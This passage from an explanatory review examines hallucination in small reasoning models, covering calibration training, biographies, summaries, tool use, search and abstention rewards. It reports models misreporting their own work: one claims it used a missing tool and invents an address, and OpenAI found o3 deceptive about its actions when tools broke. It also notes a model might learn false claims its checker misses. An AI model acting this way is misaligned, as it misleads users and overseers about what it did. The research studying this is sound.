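where $s$ is the share of attempts that were right and $c$ is 1 or 0 for the response itself. A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns 0.19 from the second part, and one with 10% earns 0.99. If an answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected value of this part is highest when $p_{\text{after}} = q$, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating.

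The table compares four versions of the 7B model, using the confidence stated after the answer where a version gives two.

| Training reward | TriviaQA right, % | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | SimpleQA right, % | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond formatting | 62.9 | 0.276 | 0.763 | 5.1 | 0.720 | 0.592 |
| Right answers only | 64.5 | 0.317 | 0.674 | 4.9 | 0.789 | 0.627 |
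| Right answers and confidence after answering | 63.6 | 0.161 | 0.814 | 4.9 | 0.546 | 0.655 |
| CALIBER | 63.0 | 0.082 | 0.809 | 5.0 | 0.296 | 0.669 |

Training that rewarded only right answers increased the calibration error on both tests. This reward is the same whatever confidence the model states, so it can't discourage overconfidence. The 30B model's calibration error on TriviaQA also rose, from 0.298 to 0.418. This doesn't happen in every model, since Skywork-OR1's calibration improved after reinforcement learning, but that model was much larger than 7B and had already been trained on R1's traces.

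CALIBER cut the 7B model's calibration error by about 70% on TriviaQA and 59% on SimpleQA, while its accuracy hardly changed. A small model can therefore learn to state more realistic confidence without learning more facts. In the 30B model, calibration error fell to 0.111 on TriviaQA and 0.399 on SimpleQA.

Finlay and colleagues also compared the two confidences, which shows what the trace adds after this training. These are the averages for the 7B model.

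| Test and outcome | Confidence before reasoning, % | Confidence after answering, % |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, right | 64.1 | 81.3 |
| TriviaQA, wrong | 51.4 | 54.0 |
| SimpleQA, right | 42.9 | 46.8 |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 37.2 | 33.9 |

On TriviaQA, the difference in stated confidence between right and wrong answers grew from about 13 points to 27. When asked whose secretary Della Street was, the model stated 20% confidence before it tried to recall the answer and 90% after its trace connected her with Perry Mason. On SimpleQA, the difference grew only from 6 points to 13, and the model was still 34% confident on average in its wrong answers. The model was trained to use its trace this way, so an ordinary small reasoning model may improve less.

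Even the best 7B result on SimpleQA has limited practical use. A model that stated 5% confidence for every answer would have a better Brier score (about 0.05) than CALIBER (0.163), although it wouldn't help a user choose between answers. CALIBER's AUROC of 0.669 means that, given one right and one wrong answer, it assigns higher confidence to the right one only about two-thirds of the time. For models under 10 billion parameters, stated confidence can help a user decide which answers about well-known facts to check, particularly after training of this kind, but high confidence in an obscure name or date is not a good reason to skip the check.

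## Does the pattern hold in long answers, summaries and tool use?

Most of the evidence comes from questions with one short answer. In other tasks, too, many reasoning models produce more unsupported content than similar models without reasoning, though OpenAI's newer models are an exception. The cause can differ by task. Long answers depend on stored knowledge, as short ones do. In summaries, much of what reasoning models add is true but missing from the source. In tool use, distilled models did far worse than the models they were compared with, but the choice of those models may explain some of the gap.

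| Task | Counted as a failure | Main pairs | Small or distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer from memory | A claim that web search results don't support | DeepSeek-V3 and R1; Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | Small, but not distilled |
| Summary of a supplied article | A summary with content the article doesn't support | DeepSeek-V3 and R1; Qwen2.5-32B and an early QwQ-32B | Small, but not distilled |
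| Tool use when the right tool is missing | A call to a missing or unsuitable tool, or an invented result | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with R1-distilled models; Qwen3 with reasoning off and on | Both |

### Biographies and other long answers

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested the two pairs in the first row on six sets of open-ended prompts, one of which asks for biographies of 183 people. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model from Qwen's developer, Alibaba. The researchers checked the answers with VeriScore, a program that uses one language model to split an answer into verifiable claims, searches Google for each claim, and uses a second model to check whether the results support it.

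The last column below is a rough estimate from the two before it, because the published percentages are averages over answers.

| Model | Claims supported, six tests, % | Supported claims per answer, six tests | Claims supported, biographies, % | Supported claims per biography | Unsupported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.4 | 21.9 | 26.5 | 10.1 | about 28 |
| QwQ-32B | 38.3 | 27.3 | 15.5 | 10.7 | about 58 |
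| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0 | 30.7 | 39.8 | 24.0 | about 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.7 | 27.0 | 31.8 | 19.0 | about 41 |

QwQ made many more claims than Qwen2.5. On the four easier tests, its answers each contained five to nine more supported claims on average. On biographies and on Factory-Hard, the test with the lowest scores, they contained barely more supported claims, so nearly all the extra claims were unsupported. This resembles what happens on SimpleQA when a model stops abstaining and most of its new answers are wrong.

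R1's result is harder to explain by answer length, because it made about as many claims per biography as V3 but fewer of them were supported. Length alone can increase the number of false claims in an answer, but in both reasoning models the individual claims were less reliable.

GPT-4o, judging general quality, still rated QwQ's answers above Qwen2.5's 68% of the time and R1's above V3's 55% of the time. A developer who chose models by such ratings would often pick the less accurate one.

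VeriScore's absolute percentages are probably too low. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also tested 183 biographies, using a checker that looks for each claim on a Wikipedia page and then in Google results. The checker agreed with human annotators on 89% of claims and found support for more than 90% of GPT-4o's. A difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole gap between that figure and V3's 40%. VeriScore may be counting many true claims as unsupported because its search didn't find the evidence. Such errors matter less when comparing models with the same checker, unless reasoning models write true claims that are harder to look up. Chen and colleagues had no human check of their results.

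### Does length explain it?

The biography study by Zhao and Liu's team was designed to measure the effect of length. When they asked GPT-4o for 500 words instead of 100, the share of supported claims fell from 94.5% to 90.5%. They tested three explanations:

- **Early errors spread.** They put false details in the first sentence and had the model continue. The later sentences were as accurate as before (91.2% against 90.8%).
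- **The preceding text is too long.** They had the model write a section on the person's early or personal life before one on the career. Lengthening the first section hardly affected the accuracy of the second.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** Accuracy was 2 to 3 points lower when the model wrote 400 words on one topic than when it wrote 200 words on each of two.

Only the third explanation, that the model runs out of reliable facts, fits the results. A small model should run out sooner, but the team tested only GPT-4o. Running out of facts may explain part of QwQ's decline, since its biographies contained nearly twice as many claims as Qwen2.5's. It can't explain R1's decline, because R1 and V3 made about the same number of claims.

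### o4-mini and its successors

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the most direct results on long answers from small reasoning models. OpenAI took prompts from LongFact, which asks about concepts and about specific objects such as people and places, and from FActScore, which asks for biographies. o3 listed the claims in each answer, then used a browser to mark each one true, false or unsure. The table gives the percentage of false claims when the tested models could not browse. The figures come from OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. Its bars were matched to models by the order of the legend, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3.

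| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| o3 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 | 9.6 | 37.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 | 3.1 | 7.8 |

o4-mini's weakness on PersonQA and SimpleQA clearly carries over to biographies, where more than a third of its claims were false. On general concepts it did better than o3, so its smaller size seems to matter mainly for facts about particular people and things.

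The successor to o3 had a tenth of o3's error rate on biographies, although the two models answer about the same share of SimpleQA questions correctly. Even gpt-5-thinking-nano, which answers only 11% of SimpleQA correctly, made far fewer false claims than o3. These models must be leaving out many claims they would get wrong. OpenAI doesn't report how many claims each model made, so some of the improvement may come from shorter or vaguer biographies.

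Results for reasoning are mixed on a harder test. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three-turn conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Outside programming, models had to cite a source for each factual claim. A claim failed if the source didn't exist or didn't support it, so a true claim with the wrong citation counted as a hallucination. In programming, a whole response failed if it used a package or function that doesn't exist.

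Without web search, smaller models failed more often. The average failure rate was 85.1% for GPT-5 nano, 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. Claude 4.5 Haiku failed 79.5% of the time on average, and Claude 4.5 Opus 60.0%. Reasoning lowered the rate to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about the same with reasoning (76.8%) as without it (75.8%). On legal questions, GPT-5.2 cited more sources as its reasoning effort increased from low to high, but its failure rate rose from 28.8% to 33.5% and then fell to 25.7%.

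A small model can learn to reason and also become more accurate in long answers. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write a reasoning trace, first with example traces and then with reinforcement learning. The reward depended on the share of supported claims and on whether a judge preferred the answer to the original model's. Across the six tests, the share of claims that were supported rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer, while supported ones rose from 23.5 to 29.0. The study used VeriScore to check claims in both training and testing, though with different underlying models, so the gain may be smaller by another measure.

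### Summaries of a supplied article

Summarization tests faithfulness to a text rather than stored knowledge, and a model can fail by adding something it knows that isn't in the text. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), some of them at the software company Vectara, describe the problem as adding unsupported information or contradicting the text. Vectara runs a public leaderboard that tracks how often models do this. A detector called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries, excluding refusals, that score below 0.5.

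Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* also reports hallucination rates measured with pairs of general-purpose language models as judges. The second column below gives the range across three pairs. The last two rows come from Vectara's later analysis, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* In each cell, the first percentage is the one without reasoning.

| Pair | HHEM | Language models as judges |
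|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3.9 → 14.3 | 2.0–3.0 → 3.1–4.4 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 1.5 → 2.4 | 1.4–1.9 → 0.9–1.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 1.3 → 1.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B-Preview | 3.0 → 16.1 | – |

R1 did worse than V3 by every method, but the gap shrank from about 10 points to between 1 and 1.5 when language models judged. For o1 and GPT-4o, the order reversed.

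The kind of content R1 adds explains much of the disagreement. One article described a programme called *Weekly Idol* and named its hosts. R1's summary called it a South Korean programme, which is true but not in the article. Vectara had five people review 50 pairs of summaries in which HHEM had flagged only one. They found unsupported content in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. Vectara calls such content benign if common knowledge or logic supports it, which was the case in 33 of R1's summaries and 7 of V3's. That leaves 13 for R1 and 12 for V3. These counts don't give overall rates because of how Vectara chose the pairs. But if a hallucination is a false claim, most of R1's additions in the sample weren't hallucinations.

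Vectara also gave R1's reasoning traces to V3 and asked it to write the summaries. V3 hallucinated in 3.3% of them, slightly less than with no trace, so the content of the traces probably doesn't cause R1's hallucinations. Vectara suggests that R1's training made it "overhelp" by adding background the user didn't ask for. This explanation is specific to summarization and nearly the opposite of the one for invented birthdays, since the model adds a fact it knows instead of making up one it doesn't know.

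A newer version of the leaderboard has more than 7,700 articles, many of them longer and more technical, and its prompt forbids models from using their own knowledge. Vectara found hallucination rates above 10% on this version for R1, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and several other reasoning models, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had a rate of 3.3%. The ban evidently didn't solve the problem, but because the articles are also harder, we can't tell how much it helped.

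Small reasoning models can do well at summarizing a supplied article. In April 2025, o3-mini at its high setting was near the top of Vectara's old leaderboard, with a hallucination rate of 0.8%. In March 2026, according to the claim-checking site Lenz, GPT-5.4 mini had a rate of 5.5% on the new leaderboard, the same as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1. A model that has stored few facts is at less of a disadvantage when the article supplies the facts it needs.

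### When the right tool is missing

Language models can use tools, such as a calculator or a restaurant database, by writing a command that other software carries out. *The Reasoning Trap* tests what models do when they lack the tool they need. It uses 296 requests in each of two settings. In the first, the user names a tool but the model has no tools. In the second, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

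For example, a user asked for the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant and named a tool for finding it, but the tool wasn't available. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". A correct response would have admitted that the tool was unavailable. R1, the judge, also counted a response as a hallucination if the model tried to call the missing tool or answered the question directly.

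| Model | No tool, % | Irrelevant tool, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8 | 54.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.3 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.5 | 99.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 96.3 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |

The distilled models did much worse, but neither started from the instruct model in the table, so they may never have learned to handle missing tools.

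Qwen3 is a fairer comparison because its parameters stay the same with reasoning on or off. Reasoning clearly raised the 8B model's hallucination rate when it had an irrelevant tool. The other three increases are small enough that chance could explain them. The irrelevant-tool prompt may also encourage failures, since it tells models to "conduct function calling" if needed without mentioning that they may decline. The no-tool prompt says only that the model is a helpful assistant.

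The study also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on tool-use problems. Training the model to call tools without writing a reasoning trace raised its hallucination rate in the no-tool setting from 34.8% to 41.4%, while training it to reason first raised the rate to 90.2%. The paper attributes the difference to the reasoning step. But the version that reasoned also scored much higher on the task, 0.45 against 0.28, so it may simply have learned more thoroughly to call a tool every time.

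Adding a sentence that forbade using tools that were not provided lowered the rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. On SimpleQA, by contrast, telling Qwen3-8B to abstain when unsure cut its wrong answers by about two thirds.

The best evidence for a general tendency comes from another training run, which used grade-school mathematics problems that involve no tools. As the model got better at mathematics, its hallucination rates rose in both settings. Practice with tools can't explain this rise, which fits the loss of refusals that *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* reports after training on solvable mathematics problems. However, the run involved a single 7B model, and the rates combine invented results, such as the restaurant's address, with failed attempts to call a tool that the user had asked for by name.

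## Do search access and different rewards reduce the problem?

Both help. Search lets a small model answer more questions correctly, while a reward that ranks abstaining above a wrong answer adds little knowledge but turns many wrong answers into abstentions. Experiments with search and rewards also test the proposed causes of hallucination. Search should help if small models invent facts because they lack knowledge, and a different reward should help a model of the same size if it invents them because training rewards guessing.

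### The same models with and without browsing

OpenAI ran its tests of long answers both without and with browsing. The table gives the percentage of false claims in each condition. The second figure in each cell comes from OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, with bars matched to models by legend order, as before.

| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | Biographies |
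|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 7.9 → 5.1 | 24.2 → 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 → 3.1 | 9.6 → 4.1 | 37.7 → 5.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9 → 0.6 | 1.8 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 → 0.9 | 3.1 → 1.9 | 7.8 → 2.1 |

Browsing cut o4-mini's hallucination rate on biographies by 86% and removed its 13-point disadvantage against o3. This is consistent with the extra errors coming from facts that o4-mini had not stored. Browsing did not help on general concepts, where o4-mini already made few errors.

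But missing facts can't be the whole explanation. When both models could browse, o4-mini still had about five times the error rate of its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, on biographies. The successor's error rate without browsing (3.7%) was also lower than o4-mini's with it (5.1%). Some of that advantage may again come from shorter or vaguer answers. The rates with browsing may also be slightly too low, because the grader also checked claims on the web and could have relied on the same mistaken pages.

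Search also affects whether longer reasoning helps. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions depend on hard-to-find information. When the model had a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered its hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. It declined slightly fewer questions (39.0%, down from 42.2%), so the improvement didn't come from abstaining more often. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left its accuracy unchanged and raised its hallucination rate by more than 10 percentage points.

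This is good evidence that longer reasoning helps most when the model can get the information it needs. But a model that reasons for longer can also search more, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from finding more documents and how much from reasoning more about them.

A model with a search tool also has to handle the tool's failures. In a test with broken browsing tools, OpenAI classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. For gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI added training tasks with disabled tools and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The rate fell to 11%. On AbstentionBench, which is less like those training tasks, gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. Both are large models and they differ in many ways, so the new reward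 may explain only part of the improvement.

### A separate reward for abstaining

*TruthRL* tests the reward better because it compares versions of the same small model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from CRAG, a test of factual question answering. The two-level reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The three-level reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

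They tested each version with and without retrieved documents on CRAG, Natural Questions, and two sets of questions that require combining several facts, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The table gives the average percentages of right, wrong and declined answers, in that order. The declined share is the remainder after the other two.

| Model and reward | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no further training | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 |
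| Qwen, two-level | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 |
| Qwen, three-level | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
| Llama, no further training | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 |
| Llama, two-level | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama, three-level | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |

With the same starting model and training questions, changing the reward lowered Llama's hallucination rate without documents from 63.3% to 20.5%. The two-level reward made both models more accurate, but it also made them guess at nearly everything. Neither started as a reasoning model, so the result shows what the reward can do in a model of this size but doesn't show how o4-mini or the models distilled from R1 came to guess.

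The three-level models were fairly good at choosing which questions to decline. If the two-level Llama had declined 48.5% of the questions at random, its share of right answers would have fallen from 36.7% to about 19%. The three-level version still got 31.0% right.

Documents, by contrast, gave the three-level models more right answers, most of which replaced abstentions. Accuracy rose by 13 points for Llama and 19 for Qwen, while wrong answers changed by less than 2 points. Documents helped less reliably without training. In the untrained Llama, they raised accuracy by 5.6 points but also raised wrong answers by one point, because the model declined less often. On MuSiQue, its hallucination rate rose from 64.7% to 73.0%. A small model can therefore still guess when it has relevant documents, particularly when the question takes several steps.

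Model size affected hallucination much less after the three-level training. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered 45.4% of the questions wrong on CRAG with documents, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered 27.1% wrong. After training, the rates were 16.2% and 18.2%. The smaller model still answered fewer questions correctly (38.1% against 58.2%), but it had learned to decline many of the questions it would otherwise have answered wrong.

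After the training, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%, and the model declined only 2.7% of the problems. That test is easy, so a loss on competition problems might not show up there. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions did much worse, declining 91.3% of the mathematics problems and solving 2.4%.

### The cost of unanswered questions

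A developer can make a model more or less cautious by changing the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $a$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above $(1+a)/2$.

*TruthRL* reports results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG with documents at four values of $a$. The first is the two-level reward.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Right, % | Wrong, % | Declined, % |
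|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Wrong answers fall at every step, as expected if the reward controls guessing. Going from −1 to 0 removes 20 wrong answers per 100 questions and loses about 4 right ones. But going from 0 to 0.5 removes fewer than 4 wrong answers and loses 6 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. That may be true for questions about drug doses but not for trivia questions.

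The researchers recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gives the highest score when they subtract the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. An abstention also counts as 0 in that score, so the score favors this reward.

A poor grader can make a model far too cautious. When the researchers used simple rules instead of a language model to judge answers in training, the model declined about 96% of the questions and got none right. The rules probably marked many right answers wrong, so the model was rarely rewarded for answering. Its hallucination rate of 3.6% would look excellent if reported without its accuracy.

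### Rewards for true statements in the trace

If false statements in the reasoning trace cause wrong answers, a reward that checks the trace should help even when it doesn't favor abstaining. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. GPT-4o-mini split each trace into factual claims and checked them against Wikipedia passages. The share of supported claims added up to 1 point to the reward. The model also earned 2 points for a right answer, 1 for refusing to answer and 1 for correct formatting, and lost 1 for a wrong answer.

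They then removed or changed parts of the reward to see which ones mattered. These are the results on 300 SimpleQA questions, with the share of right answers calculated from the other two figures.

| Reward | Right, % | Wrong, % | Declined, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.7 | 78.0 | 20.3 |
| Format only | 2.0 | 74.0 | 24.0 |
| Format and trace | 2.0 | 80.7 | 17.3 |
| Format and final answer | 2.0 | 60.7 | 37.3 |
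| All three | 1.7 | 57.7 | 40.7 |
| All three, but refusing loses a point | 1.0 | 78.7 | 20.3 |

Checking the trace reduced wrong answers when refusing earned a point, but not when refusing lost a point, the same as a wrong answer. With 300 questions, the three-point difference between the fourth and fifth rows could easily be due to chance. Ren and colleagues also trained the model with the three-level reward from *TruthRL*, which doesn't check the facts in the trace, and wrong answers fell almost as far, to 61.0%.

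The model got five of the 300 questions right both before and after training, so the whole improvement came from abstaining. This test can't support Ren and colleagues' conclusion that the model learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge. A model that knows only about 2% of the answers would do better by declining nearly every question, and five right answers are too few to tell whether this one was good at choosing which questions to answer.

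The extra abstentions do not seem to have reduced reasoning ability. Averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 47.0% on GPQA Diamond and from 29.3% to 34.0% on AIME 2025, a competition with only 30 problems. The 14-billion-parameter R1 student also improved on GPQA Diamond, and its wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 83.0% to 68.3%.

Ren and colleagues also trained the 7B model to prefer responses from R1, its original teacher, using direct preference optimization. On SimpleQA, right answers rose from 1.7% to 4.0%, but wrong answers rose from 78.0% to 88.0% and abstentions fell from 20.3% to 8.0%. A second 7B reasoning model changed in the same direction. This supports the idea that a student can copy a better-informed teacher's willingness to answer without gaining much of its knowledge. However, preference training differs from the fine-tuning DeepSeek used, so this isn't a direct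 test of how the R1 students acquired that willingness.

Li and Ng apply the check to individual sentences. A verifier compares each sentence in the trace with Wikipedia passages and scores it 1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is added to a reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. The method then adjusts the training update for each sentence. If a response has a normalized reward of +1.73, the words in any false sentence get −1.73 instead. A true sentence in a response with −0.58 gets +0.58. This is meant to prevent a right answer from reinforcing false statements made on the way to it.

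The researchers used the sentence-level method to train three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 36.7% to 67.1% on HaluEval-QA and from 33.1% to 68.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning would account for some of these gains, but the sentence-level method also beat it in tests on Qwen2.5-7B with the same training data.

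The experiment supports checking the steps as well as the answer, but it provides little evidence about guessing. HaluEval-QA doesn't let models abstain, and some of the gain may come from learning to give a valid choice. The method's final-answer reward is also no higher for "I don't know" than for a false answer.

### A chemistry model that invents parts of molecules

Reasoning traces in chemistry are easier to check because software can compare many of their claims with a molecule's structure. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for functional groups, such as carboxylic acids, that a model mentioned but that did not appear in the question, its own answer or the reference answer. They followed an 8-billion-parameter model through successive stages of training, with 16,107 responses at each stage.

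The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fabricated 34.7% of the groups it claimed. Fine-tuning on chemistry problems with reasoning traces reduced this to 22.1%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer left it at 22.6%. In a final stage, the reward gave a correct answer its usual credit only if the checker found no fabricated group in the trace, and gave extra credit for naming groups that were present. The rate fell to 4.3%, with no loss of performance on the chemistry tasks.

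Atmakuru and Goyal found that answer-only rewards can reinforce particular false statements, but here they did not noticeably raise the overall rate of fabrication. They also did little to reduce it, partly because fabricated claims had almost no relation to whether the answer was right. When the task was to produce a molecule from a description, about 31% of the exactly correct answers came with at least one fabricated group in the trace.

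Cleaner traces don't necessarily lead to better answers. When Li and colleagues replaced functional groups in the trace with wrong ones, only 1–11% of previously right answers became wrong, compared with 16–78% when they made the same change in the question. The model evidently relied much more on the question than on its trace.

The 4.3% figure warrants caution because it comes from one training run, and the same checker supplied the reward and measured the result. The checker detects only certain phrasings, so the model could have learned to make false claims that it misses. The trained model also wrote its complete answer within the trace more often, in 22% of responses rather than 14%. It may have learned to choose a molecule early and then describe it, which would make its claims match the molecule without making its reasoning more careful.

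The result probably generalizes best to tasks where the prompt contains the evidence, such as summarizing an article. In this study, each question supplies a molecule or a description of one, so the model can learn to keep its claims consistent with it. If a question instead asks for a minor politician's birthday, a checker could penalize false dates during training, but a model that has never learned the right date can only guess or leave it out. KnowRL is closer to that case, and its reward for true statements reduced wrong answers only when the model could also earn credit for declining to answer.
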